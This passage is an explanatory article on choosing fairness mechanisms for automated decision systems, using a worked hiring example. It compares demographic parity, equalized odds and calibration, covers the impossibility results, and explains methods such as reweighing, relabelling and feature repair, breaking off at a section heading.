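# Choosing a fairness mechanism: how labels, access to group membership and the fairness definition decide what can be used

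## What is a fairness mechanism, and what information does it use?

A fairness mechanism is a technical method that changes a predictive model's data, training or decisions so that its treatment of different groups of people meets, or comes closer to meeting, a stated definition of fairness. The groups are usually ones that discrimination law protects, such as races or sexes. The models are part of automated decision systems, which use statistical patterns in past cases to predict something about a new person, such as whether a defendant will miss a court date, a borrower will repay or an applicant would do well in a job.

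These systems are common. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports that over 60% of the US population lives in places where judges use risk assessment tools. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) cites a 2021 survey in which 94% of employers in the US, the UK and Germany used some automated tool to filter or rank candidates. Many of those tools are simple filters. The paper also cites a more relevant 2020 industry survey, in which 41% of US firms used algorithms to predict how well a worker would fit.

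A model that learns from past decisions tends to repeat their flaws. Pessach and Shmueli (2020) describe two well-known cases in their survey of the field. A tool in the US criminal justice system wrongly predicted future crime for African-Americans at twice the rate it did for white people, and Amazon found that its AI hiring system disadvantaged women, possibly because most of the historical records came from men. Deleting the race or sex column does not reliably fix the problem because other columns often carry the same information, so researchers have looked for mechanisms that do more.

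### The parts of a decision system

The notation mostly follows *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan. The features, X, are the information the system has about a person, such as years of experience or answers to a questionnaire. The sensitive attribute, A, is the characteristic that defines the groups being compared. It may be one of the features, stored in a separate file, or not recorded at all.

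The ground truth, Y*, is the outcome or quality that the decision is about. The recorded label, Y, is the value that stands in for it in the data, and a model learns only from Y. Many papers write Y for both, which hides the problems that arise when the two differ.

How much Y differs from Y* varies by field. In criminal justice, the target is a new offence, but the standard research dataset records a new arrest within two years. As *Towards the Right Kind of Fairness in AI* (2021) points out, the police may never catch a person who reoffends. In credit, the target is default, but the US Federal Reserve data in *Classification* record whether a person was 90 days late on an account, or had a new collection account or public record item, within a set period.

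Hiring is harder still. Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, read the websites of 18 companies that sell algorithmic screening tests and found that the sellers generally let the client choose the outcome to predict, such as performance reviews, sales numbers or how long employees stay. They doubt that anyone could define an objective measure of a good employee. Performance reviews are a risky substitute because stereotypes about competence may bias supervisors' evaluations against female and black employees, according to research cited by Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues (2023) in *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*.

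From the features the model computes a score, R, its estimate of how likely a positive label is. The ideal score is the conditional probability

r(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x),

that is, the share of positive labels among people with exactly the features x. The decision, written Ŷ, is yes (Ŷ = 1) when the score exceeds a threshold t, and no otherwise. Where to put t depends on what mistakes cost. If a wrong yes and a wrong no are equally bad, the best threshold is 1/2. Suppose instead that a bad loan loses six times what a good loan earns, the ratio that *Classification* uses for illustration. A loan to someone with repayment probability p then pays off only if p > 6(1 − p), so the threshold rises to 6/7, or about 86%.

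### An employer with one threshold

In this example, an employer screens 1,000 people from each of two groups, using the same model and threshold for everyone. The recorded label is a supervisor's rating of good or not good. In real hiring, rejected applicants never get a rating, but this example initially assumes that all 2,000 people have one.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People screened | 1,000 | 1,000 |
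| With a good rating | 600 | 400 |
| of whom the model selects | 480 | 280 |
| Without a good rating | 400 | 600 |
| of whom the model selects | 80 | 90 |
| Selection rate | 56% | 37% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 70% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 15% |

The selection rate is the share of a group that the model selects, which is 560 of 1,000 people in group 1 and 370 of 1,000 in group 2. The true positive rate is the share selected among people with a good rating, which is 480 of 600 in group 1 and 280 of 400 in group 2. The false positive rate is the share selected among people without a good rating, which is 80 of 400 in group 1 and 90 of 600 in group 2. The base rate, the share of a group with a good rating, is 60% in group 1 and 40% in group 2.

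An employer who looked only at accuracy would notice almost nothing. The model agrees with the supervisor in 800 cases in group 1 and 790 in group 2. It even passes over the same number of well-rated people in each group, 120. But those 120 are a fifth of the well-rated people in group 1 and three tenths of them in group 2. The US criminal justice tool showed a similar pattern, with about the same accuracy for both races and very different kinds of error. (There a "positive" was a prediction of crime, so a false positive hurt the person. In hiring a positive is a job offer or an interview, and the person who suffers is the one the model wrongly rejects.)

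These figures depend on different information. Calculating the selection rates requires only the decisions and group membership, so the gap of 19 percentage points does not depend on the supervisors' ratings. The true and false positive rates assume that those ratings are correct. If supervisors rated group 2 too harshly, the 70% and 15% still describe agreement with the supervisors but may be quite inaccurate about who can do the job.

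### Where a mechanism can act

Researchers classify fairness mechanisms by when they intervene, and recent reviews, such as *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026), still use the same categories.

Pre-processing changes the training data before a model is trained on it. The employer might give some past records more weight than others, correct labels that look suspect, or alter features so that they reveal less about group membership. The employer can then train a model with any algorithm, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) names this independence from the model as the main advantage. However, nobody knows in advance how accurate the resulting model will be. Pre-processing also requires access to the training data, so a customer who buys a finished model can't use it. It seems to be the most popular choice in practice.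 *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (2025) found it in 37.9% of the GitHub projects it examined, compared with 17.2% for post-processing.

In-processing mechanisms add a fairness requirement to the model's training. Ordinary training minimizes the model's errors on the training data, while in-processing also aims to keep the gap between groups small. The developer can explicitly set how much weight each aim gets. In-processing requires control over the training process, and a method built for one type of model may not work for another.

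Post-processing adjusts a model's outputs without changing the data or the model. Its simplest form gives each group its own threshold. If the employer lowered the threshold for group 2 only, more people in that group would get a yes, and neither the group's true positive rate nor its false positive rate could fall. The method requires no retraining and works even on a bought model whose inner workings are secret. However, the system needs each person's group to choose the threshold. Fairlearn, an open-source software library, offers a tool of this kind, which needs the sensitive attribute at deployment as well as during fitting, according to its documentation. The usual objection to group-specific thresholds is that two applicants who differ only in group can get different answers.

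Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) stress in *ABCFair* that the stage at which a method intervenes limits who can use it. For example, a company that publishes a dataset cannot guarantee that the models others train on it will be fair, and a company that buys a model cannot change the data it was trained on.

### When the information has to be there

An employer may have labels or group membership data at one point in a system's life but not at another, so asking only whether the employer has the data is too coarse. There are at least four such points to distinguish.

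Training requires recorded labels, because the model learns from labelled examples. It requires group membership only if the mechanism uses it. Many in-processing methods use group membership only during training, to penalise differences between groups, and the finished model does not take the group as an input.

Developers then tune the model by adjusting its settings on held-out data, which are labelled records kept out of training. *Optimisation Strategies for Ensuring Fairness in Machine Learning* (2024) describes methods that need the sensitive attribute only in this smaller set. One of them picks the settings that keep the error low for the worst-off group in the held-out data. For an employer, this is much easier than finding out the group of everyone in the training data. A sample of staff who agreed to state their ethnicity might be enough, if it is large and reasonably representative.

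Decision time is when the system makes a prediction about a new person. The label is never available then, because it is what the system is predicting. Group membership may or may not be available. *AdapFair* (2024) distinguishes an "attribute-aware" setting, where the group is known in both training and deployment, from a blind one, where it is known only in training, and gives privacy, the cost of collection and incomplete records as reasons for the difference. A rule that takes the group as an input at decision time is group-aware, and a rule that does not is group-blind. The technical literature often calls decision time "test time", which is easily confused with the use of a test dataset. A developer may have a test dataset that records everyone's race and still lack access to race at test time, because next month's applicants will not have stated theirs.

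The last stage is the audit, which checks what the system did. Comparing selection rates requires the decisions and each person's group membership. Comparing error rates also requires labels, which arrive late because a supervisor needs months to form a view of a new hire. The auditor need not be the employer. *Optimisation Strategies for Ensuring Fairness in Machine Learning* mentions trusted third parties and cryptographic techniques as ways to encourage people to share sensitive data they would rather not give to the decision maker.

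Several of the hiring vendors that Raghavan and colleagues studied in 2019 used group membership to adjust their models but not to score applicants. They built a model, tested it for differences in selection rates between groups, changed the model or the data if they found any, and tested again. Two of them, HireVue and pymetrics, removed features that correlated strongly with the protected attribute or reduced their weight. The vendors did all this before the model scored any real applicants, and they needed group membership for the people in the test sample.

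Conversely, an application form may ask for sex and ethnicity when the old personnel files used to train the model record neither. The employer could then technically use a group-aware rule, but nobody can fit separate thresholds until there are some labelled records that include group membership.

### What the choice depends on

Pessach and Shmueli write in *A Review on Fairness in Machine Learning* (*ACM Computing Surveys*, 2022) that which method to choose depends on whether the ground truth is available, whether the sensitive attribute is available at test time, and which definition of fairness one wants.

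Pessach and Shmueli infer from what each type of mechanism needs that the choice depends on the ground truth, access to group membership at test time and the fairness definition. Access matters because post-processing requires the final decision maker to know a person's group, which law or privacy may prevent. The definition matters because post-processing can make it easier to remove differences in selection rates completely, but that is not always the goal. The ground truth matters because, as they note earlier in the survey, any comparison of error rates relies on the actual outcomes and assumes that the groups' base rates were not obtained in a biased way.

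They did not measure any of this. The benchmark studies they cite found that no method performed best in every case, and that results changed with the dataset, the fairness measure and even how researchers split the data. These findings fit the part of the claim about definitions but provide little evidence for the other two conditions, which rest on argument. The argument is good, at least in simple cases. For example, no experiment is needed to show that a rule with a separate threshold for each group cannot run without group membership.

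Pessach and Shmueli's list seems to need two refinements. First, the ground truth has to be accurate as well as available, because the usual problem is a label that is available but wrong. In the example, the employer has a rating for everyone, but it is unclear whether the ratings can be trusted. Second, the list leaves out control over the system. An employer who licenses a screening model from a vendor may have trustworthy ratings, permission to use group membership and a clear idea of fairness, and still be unable to change how the model is trained. Pessach and Shmueli do remark that in-processing is tied to the learning algorithm, but they don't include this in their list.

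Which fairness mechanism the employer can use depends largely on whether supervisors rated the two groups by the same standard, whether the screening software may use an applicant's group membership, and which gap the employer wants to close. The employer has to trust the ratings to raise the 70% to 80%, but not to raise the 37% to 56%.

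## Which fairness definition is wanted, and what must be known to apply it?

An employer who wants to treat two groups fairly must first specify which difference between them matters. *Can We Trust Fair-AI?* (Ruggieri, Alvarez and colleagues, 2023) counts more than 20 definitions of fairness from philosophy, economics and machine learning. Most compare statistics across groups. Others compare individuals, or compare a person's outcome with the one that same person would have had in a different group.

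### Definitions that compare groups

Demographic parity, or statistical parity, requires the same selection rate in every group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 2).

Hardly any real system meets this exactly, so auditors measure the gap as a difference or a ratio. The employer in the example selects 56% of group 1 and 37% of group 2, a difference of 19 percentage points and a ratio of 0.66. The four-fifths rule in US discrimination law uses the ratio. Pessach and Shmueli describe it as requiring that the selection rate for any race, sex or ethnic group be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Group 2 would need a rate of at least 44.8% to pass.

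Ruggieri and colleagues note that comparing groups' rates by difference or by ratio can give different answers about which groups are worst off. Rates of 10% and 5% are only 5 points apart, but their ratio is 0.5, well below the 0.8 that the four-fifths rule requires. Rates of 90% and 75% are 15 points apart, but pass the rule with a ratio of 0.83.

Demographic parity doesn't restrict who is selected within each group. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, object that a system could accept qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other, as long as the percentages match. This can happen unintentionally when there is little training data on one group. They also object that demographic parity rules out even a perfect predictor when base rates differ. For example, a perfect model of the supervisors' ratings would select 60%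 of group 1 and 40% of group 2.

Hardt and his co-authors proposed two alternatives. Equalized odds requires that people with the same outcome have the same chance of a yes, whatever their group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 2), for both y = 1 and y = 0.

Equalized odds requires both groups to have the same true positive rate (y = 1) and the same false positive rate (y = 0). Equal opportunity keeps only the condition for y = 1. In lending, it means that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in both groups, with no requirement for those who would default. A perfect predictor satisfies both definitions, so a more accurate model makes them easier to meet. Hardt and colleagues see this as a major advantage because it gives the decision maker a reason to collect better data on every group. Pessach and Shmueli warn that equalizing only one type of error can widen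 the gap in the other.

Predictive parity starts from the decision and looks at the outcome. A yes must mean the same thing in both groups:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = 1) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = 2).

In the example, 480 of the 560 people selected from group 1 (85.7%) have a good rating, compared with 280 of the 370 selected from group 2 (75.7%). A manager who knew these figures would have reason to trust the model's recommendations less for group 2.

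Calibration applies the same idea to the score. Among people with any given score s, the share with a positive outcome must be the same in both groups:

P(Y = 1 | R = s, A = 1) = P(Y = 1 | R = s, A = 2).

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, use a stricter version, calibration within groups, in which the share of people with a given score who turn out positive must also equal that score in each group. For example, 70% of the people in each group who score 0.7 must turn out positive.

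Chouldechova (2017) points out in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that a calibrated score can still violate predictive parity. Suppose everyone above the threshold scores either 0.7 or 0.9, and both scores are accurate in both groups. If most of the selected people in group 1 score 0.9 and most of those in group 2 score 0.7, selected people in group 1 are more likely to have the predicted outcome. The employer's 85.7% and 75.7% could therefore come from a perfectly calibrated model.

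### Definitions that compare individuals or causes

All the definitions so far use only totals of outcomes, decisions and group membership. Two employers could have identical totals even if one rejects people in group 2 for lacking a certificate the job requires and the other rejects them because of where they live. Hardt and colleagues prove that no test based only on these totals can tell such cases apart in general. Totals can also hide local problems, since a company might select half of each group overall while one branch favours group 1 and another favours group 2.

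Individual fairness requires similar people to get similar decisions. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed it in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011). In Pessach and Shmueli's notation, d(i, j) is the distance between persons i and j, and the condition is

|P(Ŷᵢ = y) − P(Ŷⱼ = y)| ≤ ε whenever d(i, j) ≈ 0,

where each probability depends on that person's own features and ε is a small tolerance.

The distance d is hard to choose because it has to reflect the task. For job applicants it would weigh skills, and for borrowers, ability to repay. Somebody must decide, for example, whether a two-year career break makes two otherwise identical applicants different. Hardt and colleagues accept that fairness should depend on the task but doubt that people can easily find a suitable measure, which is one reason they preferred to work with outcomes.

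Counterfactual fairness requires that a person would have received the same decision if they had belonged to the other group. The comparison must change the person's group and any features that group membership affects. For example, if sex affects which subject people study, and the subject affects the score, the comparison must use the subject the person would have studied if their sex had been different. Applying this definition therefore requires a causal model, usually a diagram of which features influence which others.

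Ruggieri and colleagues list the problems with such models. Experts may disagree about the diagram, and even when they agree, the answer may be impossible to calculate from observed data. Some scholars also question whether it makes sense to imagine changing a person's race while keeping the person the same.

### What each check requires

| Definition | What must match | Recorded labels | Group membership | Also needed |
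|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity, four-fifths ratio | Selection rates | No | Yes | Nothing |
| Equal opportunity | True positive rates | Yes, including for rejected people | Yes | Nothing |
| Equalized odds | True and false positive rates | Yes, including for rejected people | Yes | Nothing |
| Predictive parity | Share of selected people with a positive outcome | Yes, for selected people | Yes | Nothing |
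| Calibration within groups | Share with a positive outcome at each score | Yes, at every score | Yes | The scores themselves |
| Individual fairness | Decisions for similar people | No | Only if the similarity measure uses it | A similarity measure |
| Counterfactual fairness | A person's decision in the actual and the imagined group | No, for the comparison itself | Yes | A causal model |

These are the requirements for checking a system. Achieving a definition can take different information, which depends on the mechanism.

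Definitions that look alike can require different labels, as the column on labels shows. An employer eventually learns how the people it hired perform, so it can check predictive parity from its own records. To check equal opportunity, it would also have to know how many of the rejected applicants would have done well. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2021), in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, doubt that a bank would lend to applicants who fail its risk assessment just to learn whether they would repay. In their view, making some positive decisions at random would often be the only way to establish whether a system in use satisfies equalized odds. Without such decisions, the developer knows only that the system satisfied equalized odds on past data.

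### How the definitions conflict

Suppose the employer chooses equalized odds and lowers the threshold for group 2 until the model selects 320 people with a good rating and 120 without. (In this example a single threshold happens to hit both targets.)

| | Group 1 | Group 2 before | Group 2 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 80% | 70% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 15% | 20% |
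| Selection rate | 56% | 37% | 44% |
| Selected people with a good rating | 85.7% | 75.7% | 72.7% |

Equalized odds now holds. The gap in selection rates has narrowed from 19 percentage points to 12, but the ratio of the rates, 0.79, is just below the four-fifths threshold. The gap in precision, the share of selected people whose true label is positive, has grown from 10 points to 13.

Further changes to the threshold would not help. To match group 1's selection rate, the employer would have to select 560 people from group 2, where only 400 have a good rating. Even with a flawless ranking, 160 of those selected would not have a good rating, a false positive rate of 27%. Predictive parity would probably require a higher threshold for group 2, since people with higher scores are more likely to have good ratings, but that would reject more of the group's well-rated people.

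The best-known real case is COMPAS, a US criminal justice tool. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the tool's false positive rates differed by race. Northpointe, the tool's developer, replied that a high-risk label meant the same chance of reoffending for both races. Chouldechova examined the records of 6,150 defendants from Broward County and found that both claims were right. The scores were roughly calibrated and satisfied predictive parity at cutoffs of 4 or higher on the ten-point scale, but the error rates differed at every cutoff.

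She also showed why. Let p be a group's base rate, PPV the share of selected people with a positive outcome, TPR the true positive rate and FPR the false positive rate. In a group of N people, the model correctly selects p × TPR × N people and wrongly selects (1 − p) × FPR × N. By the definition of PPV, the ratio of wrong to correct selections is (1 − PPV)/PPV. Rearranging gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

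If two groups have the same PPV and true positive rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. For the employer, a PPV of 85.7% and a true positive rate of 80% imply a false positive rate of 20% in group 1 but 8.9% in group 2. An exception is a model that never selects anyone with a negative outcome, because then PPV is 1 and both false positive rates are zero. COMPAS had false positive rates far from zero, and the recorded rate of reoffending was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

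Kleinberg and his co-authors proved a similar result for scores. They considered three conditions: calibration within groups, equal average scores in both groups among people with a positive outcome, and likewise among people with a negative outcome. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect.

The reasoning is short. Calibration makes a group's average score equal its base rate p. Let u be the average score of people with a positive outcome and v that of people with a negative outcome. Then p = pu + (1 − p)v, or

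p(1 − u) = (1 − p)v.

If u and v are the same in both groups but p differs, the equation can hold for both groups only when u = 1 and v = 0, meaning prediction is perfect. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version, so allowing small violations does not remove the problem. Their results apply to any way of assigning scores, including human judgement.

### What the 2026 work adds

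Three papers from 2026 fill in cases that the earlier theorems left out. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, look at demographic parity together with equalized odds. A group's selection rate is

p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR.

If both groups have the same true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR), the difference between their selection rates is the difference in base rates multiplied by (TPR − FPR). This difference is zero only if the base rates are equal or TPR equals FPR. When TPR equals FPR, the model selects qualified and unqualified people at the same rate, so it is no better than random selection.

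An invented mortgage example has 6,000 experienced workers, a third of whom repay on time, and 2,000 young workers, 10% of whom do. Selecting 30% of each group at random satisfies both demographic parity (equal selection rates) and equalized odds (equal true and false positive rates). A more useful model, with a true positive rate of 70% and a false positive rate of 30% in both groups, selects 43% of the experienced workers and 34% of the young ones. If the bank keeps the true positive rate at 70% but selects 30% of each group, the false positive rate becomes 10% for experienced workers and 26% for young ones.

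Bargh and colleagues, who work at the Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security, note that Dutch practice often relies on demographic parity because it needs no ground truth. They recommend comparing base rates before relying on demographic parity. This is sensible but hard to do where parity is most popular, since an organisation without trustworthy labels doesn't know its base rates.

*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) covers the remaining pair. When base rates differ, a calibrated score cannot have the same distribution in each group, because calibration makes each group's average score equal its base rate. Both conditions can hold if they apply only to the yes decisions. The employer could satisfy demographic parity and predictive parity by selecting 300 people from each group, 240 with a good rating and 60 without. However, it would then select 40% of the well-rated people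 in group 1 and 60% of those in group 2.

The paper also puts a price on compromise. For yes-or-no decisions, its bound is

|TPR − FPR| ≤ (selection gap + error gap) / (base rate gap),

where the error gap is the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates. After the employer's adjustment, the error gap is zero, the selection gap is 0.12 and the base rate gap is 0.20, so TPR − FPR can be at most 0.60. It is exactly 0.60. If the employer wanted equal error rates and a selection gap of only 5 points, the limit would fall to 0.25, and the model would barely distinguish people with good ratings from the rest.

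The theorem in the title is broader. Whatever finite list of statistical criteria a model satisfies, the groups can still differ on some other criterion. This seems less alarming than it sounds, because the theorem counts any difference in the groups' data as potential unfairness, including differences nobody would object to. In the paper's test on COMPAS data, the remaining difference became too small to measure after only two well-chosen criteria.

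All these results treat base rates as fixed. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, let people respond to the decision rule, and the classic conflict between equal error rates and predictive parity can then disappear. In their model, complying with a requirement costs each person some amount c, and a favourable decision is worth r. A person complies if

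c ≤ r × (TPR − FPR),

that is, if the better chance of a yes is worth the cost. The institution first equalizes the error rates. It then adjusts r separately for each group until the same share of both groups complies. With equal base rates, predictive parity follows.

But the same decision now has different consequences for different groups, such as a larger fine or a smaller benefit. Penn and Patty show that this is unavoidable when one group faces higher costs across the board, which is a common way to model disadvantage. If neither group does, the institution can always keep the consequences equal, though it may have to discourage compliance to do so. The result applies to behaviour that people can still change, like paying tax, and not to past crimes or medical conditions. It might apply to an employer whose applicants decide whether to train for the job, but the employer would probably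 have to offer one group more for the same post.

### Choosing between the definitions

The theorems show which fairness definitions cannot be satisfied together, but not which one to give up. Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly decline to make a recommendation. Developers often choose without stating their reasons. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) finds that normative assumptions often stay implicit in both AI practice and legal reasoning.

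Much of the disagreement over fairness definitions comes from different assumptions about the data. One view, "what you see is what you get", assumes that the records reflect the real differences between people that matter for the task. The opposing view, "we're all equal", assumes that the groups are essentially the same, and that differences in the records come from how society produced or measured them. Anyone who trains on the data as they stand has adopted the first view, perhaps without noticing. The data alone cannot show which view is right, because the question is whether the data are accurate.

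Equalized odds, equal opportunity and predictive parity compare decisions with recorded outcomes, so they make sense if those outcomes are right. Demographic parity makes sense if the groups are really equal in the quality being judged. Most of the conflicts described by the impossibility results then disappear, because they arise when outcome rates differ between groups. Suppose that two groups are the same size and 600 people in each can do the job, but supervisors gave 200 of those in group 2 a bad rating. A model that selected 480 of the capable people and 80 of the others from each group would satisfy demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity at once. It would still look unfair if judged by the supervisors' ratings.

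There is a great deal of evidence of bias in areas like policing, education and hiring, which is a reason to distrust the data. Wrong labels affect some fairness definitions much more than others, but accurate labels would not resolve every objection. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes statistical bias, where the data misrepresent the world as it is, from societal bias, where the data accurately record an unjust world. Even a perfect record of every crime would reflect social conditions and choices about what counts as a crime.

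The "we're all equal" view has weaknesses too. If the groups differ today in something that matters to the decision, equal selection rates can mean rejecting a stronger applicant for a weaker one because of group membership. Equal rates can also hurt the people they are meant to help. Wachter and her co-authors, who are generally critical of trusting past data, give the example of a bank that enforces demographic parity and lends to people who can't repay because past bias has kept their salaries low. The resulting bankruptcies would make the inequality worse.

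Wachter and colleagues call a fairness definition "bias preserving" if a model that reproduces the recorded labels perfectly is guaranteed to satisfy it, and "bias transforming" if not. A model that copied the employer's supervisors exactly would have a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of 0% in both groups, so it would satisfy equalized odds however prejudiced the supervisors were. It would also satisfy predictive parity, but it would fail demographic parity because its selection rates would be 60% and 40%.

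Of 20 definitions from a 2018 review, the test classes 13 as bias preserving, including two that pass only if perfect prediction is possible without using the protected attribute. Demographic parity, individual fairness and counterfactual fairness are classed as bias transforming. Individual fairness is a less clear case, because a similarity measure built from biased exam results would carry the bias into the decisions.

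Wachter and colleagues argue that bias-preserving definitions treat the status quo as a neutral starting point and so risk locking in past injustice, which they consider a poor match for the aims of EU law. The name "bias-preserving" is somewhat loaded, because when the label is whether someone repaid a loan, a definition that respects it also preserves useful information about who can afford to borrow. Wachter and colleagues also say that bias-transforming definitions are not automatically appropriate. These require an explicit decision about which differences to allow, and a developer could make that decision in its own favour. For example, conditional demographic parity requires equal selection rates across groups only among people who share a chosen characteristic, such as salary, and a developer might choose one that explains away most of the gap. Wachter and colleagues want developers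 to publish these choices so that regulators and the people affected can challenge them.

An employer might want equal selection rates because it believes that supervisors underrate group 2. In that case, the extra people it hires should do as well as anyone else under a fair assessment. Or it might accept the ratings but think that applicants should not be disadvantaged by worse schools or fewer chances to gain experience. Then some of the new hires may need more training, and the employer should budget for it.

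## How do the mechanisms work, and what does each one need?

Once the employer has decided which gap to close, it needs a procedure for closing it. The main procedures can all start from the same 2,000 rated people, but some need group membership only for the old records, while others also need it for every new applicant.

### Relabelling and reweighing

In the employer's records, 60% of group 1 and 40% of group 2 have a good rating. A model trained on these records will tend to reproduce the difference, so one remedy is to even out the records before training. *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (Kamiran and Calders, 2011) describes several ways to do this, all aimed at equal selection rates.

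Relabelling, which they call massaging, changes some of the labels. It turns M negative labels in the disadvantaged group into positive ones and M positive labels in the other group into negative ones, so the overall share of positive labels stays the same. The number needed is

M = d × n₁ × n₂ / (n₁ + n₂),

where d is the difference between the base rates, and n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups. The employer has d = 0.2 and two groups of 1,000, so M = 100. Afterwards each group has 500 good ratings.

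The employer picks the people by training an ordinary model and ranking everyone by score. It upgrades the highest-scoring people in group 2 who lack a good rating and downgrades the lowest-scoring people in group 1 who have one. These are the borderline cases, so changing them should do the least harm to accuracy. In Kamiran and Calders' example of ten job applicants, four of five men and two of five women got a yes. One swap evens this out. The successful man with the lowest score (69%) becomes a no, and the unsuccessful woman with the highest score (40%) becomes a yes.

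Kamiran and Calders concede that relabelling is rather intrusive. Reweighing leaves the labels alone and gives each record a weight instead:

w(a, y) = P(A = a) × P(Y = y) / P(A = a, Y = y).

The top of the fraction is the share of records that would have this group and label if the two were unrelated, and the bottom is the actual share. Half of the employer's records belong to each group and half have a good rating, so the top is always 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

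| | People | Share of records | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, good rating | 600 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 500 |
| Group 1, no good rating | 400 | 0.20 | 1.25 | 500 |
| Group 2, good rating | 400 | 0.20 | 1.25 | 500 |
| Group 2, no good rating | 600 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 500 |

During training, a mistake about a well-rated person in group 2 now counts as 1.25 mistakes, and a mistake about a well-rated person in group 1 counts as 0.83. If the learning algorithm can't handle weights, the employer can instead copy some records and drop others until each row has 500, choosing them at random or from the borderline cases.

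Neither method guarantees equal selection rates. Kamiran and Calders argue only that a model trained on balanced data is likely to make more balanced decisions. Suppose the reweighed model has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% in both groups. On the weighted records, it selects half of each group. But new applicants have no weights, and if 60% of group 1 and 40% of group 2 would again earn a good rating, the model selects 56% of group 1 and 44% of group 2. It satisfies equalized odds but not the equal selection rates the employer asked for.

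The new labels or weights exist only in the training data, so the finished model doesn't need an applicant's group membership. Kamiran and Calders designed their methods to work this way.

### Repairing the features

Feature repair changes the features and leaves the labels as they are. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (2014) bases it on a link between unequal selection and how well group membership can be predicted. If an employer selects one group much more often, its decisions help an outsider guess each person's group. Suppose the outsider guesses "group 1" for everyone the employer selects and "group 2" for everyone else. The guess is wrong for 44% of group 1 and 37% of group 2, an average of 40.5%, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

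More generally, if a rule fails the four-fifths test and selects a share β of the disadvantaged group, an outsider can guess people's group from its decisions with an average error of at most 1/2 − β/8. For β = 0.37, this is 45.4%. So if the best model for predicting group from the features has an average error above 45.4%, no hiring model based on those features can select 37% of group 2 and fail the four-fifths test.

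The repair makes each feature uninformative about group. It replaces a person's value x with

x̄ = F_M⁻¹(F_a(x)).

F_a(x) is the person's rank within their own group a, expressed as a fraction. F_M⁻¹ gives the value at that rank in a common distribution, which is built by taking the median of the groups' values at each rank. With two groups, the median is the midpoint of their two values.

The paper illustrates this with invented SAT scores. Women average 550 with a standard deviation of 100, and men average 400 with a standard deviation of 50. A woman with 750 and a man with 500 have the same rank within their sex, so both receive 625. Ranks within each group stay the same, so a company can still prefer the strongest applicants from each. The method treats people of equal rank as equally strong, which makes sense if the groups are really alike and the test measures them differently.

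Full repair may discard useful information, so the user can choose a partial repair. A setting λ between 0 and 1 moves each value that fraction of the way toward its fully repaired value. At λ = 0.5, the man's 500 becomes 562.5 and the woman's 750 becomes 687.5. The method also repairs each feature separately, so a combination of two features can still reveal a person's group even when each feature has the same distribution in both groups.

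Although this is pre-processing, the formula needs a person's group at decision time. If a model is trained on repaired scores, a new applicant's raw 500 must be repaired too, and the repaired score depends on the applicant's sex. *Group-blind optimal transport to group parity and its constrained variants* (2023) develops repairs that do not require each person's group. It may also be possible to rank people within a different attribute that correlates with group. For example, the University of Texas admits the top tenth of every high school class in the state, and the school a student attends correlates with race.

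### Learning a new description of each person

Feature repair follows a fixed formula. *Learning Fair Representations* (Zemel, Wu and colleagues, 2013) instead trains a system to describe people with as much information as possible while hiding their group.

The system has K prototypes, which are points v₁ to v_K in the space of features. It assigns each person to the prototypes by probability, with nearer prototypes getting more:

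P(k | x) = exp(−d(x, v_k)) / Σⱼ exp(−d(x, vⱼ)),

where d is a distance. These K probabilities become the new description of the person. Each prototype also has a number w_k between 0 and 1, its own prediction of a positive label. A person's score is the average of these numbers, weighted by the person's probabilities.

Training chooses the prototypes and their predictions to minimize

c_z L_z + c_x L_x + c_y L_y.

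L_z adds up, over all prototypes, the difference between the groups' average probabilities of being assigned to each prototype. L_x measures how badly the prototypes reconstruct the original features, and L_y measures how badly the scores predict the recorded labels. The developer sets the three constants to weight these terms.

If L_z reaches zero, both groups have the same average score, but their selection rates can still differ once the employer applies a threshold. Suppose two prototypes have predictions of 0.8 and 0.2, and each group's average probability is one half for each prototype, so both groups average 0.5. Everyone in group 2 might have probabilities of one half and score 0.5, while half of group 1 sits entirely at the first prototype and scores 0.8, and the other half sits entirely at the second and scores 0.2. A threshold of 0.6 would then select half of group 1 and nobody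 from group 2.

Zemel and colleagues intended an impartial party to build the new descriptions and give only those to a vendor, which could train any classifier on them. They also hoped to promote individual fairness, since the mapping gives people with similar features similar descriptions.

The basic version computes the description from a new applicant's features alone. An extended version also needs the applicant's group, because it weights the features differently in each group. Economics grades could matter more in one community, for example, and sport in another. Besides demographic parity, the approach can target equalized odds or equal opportunity, as Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018) do in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*.

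### Penalties and constraints

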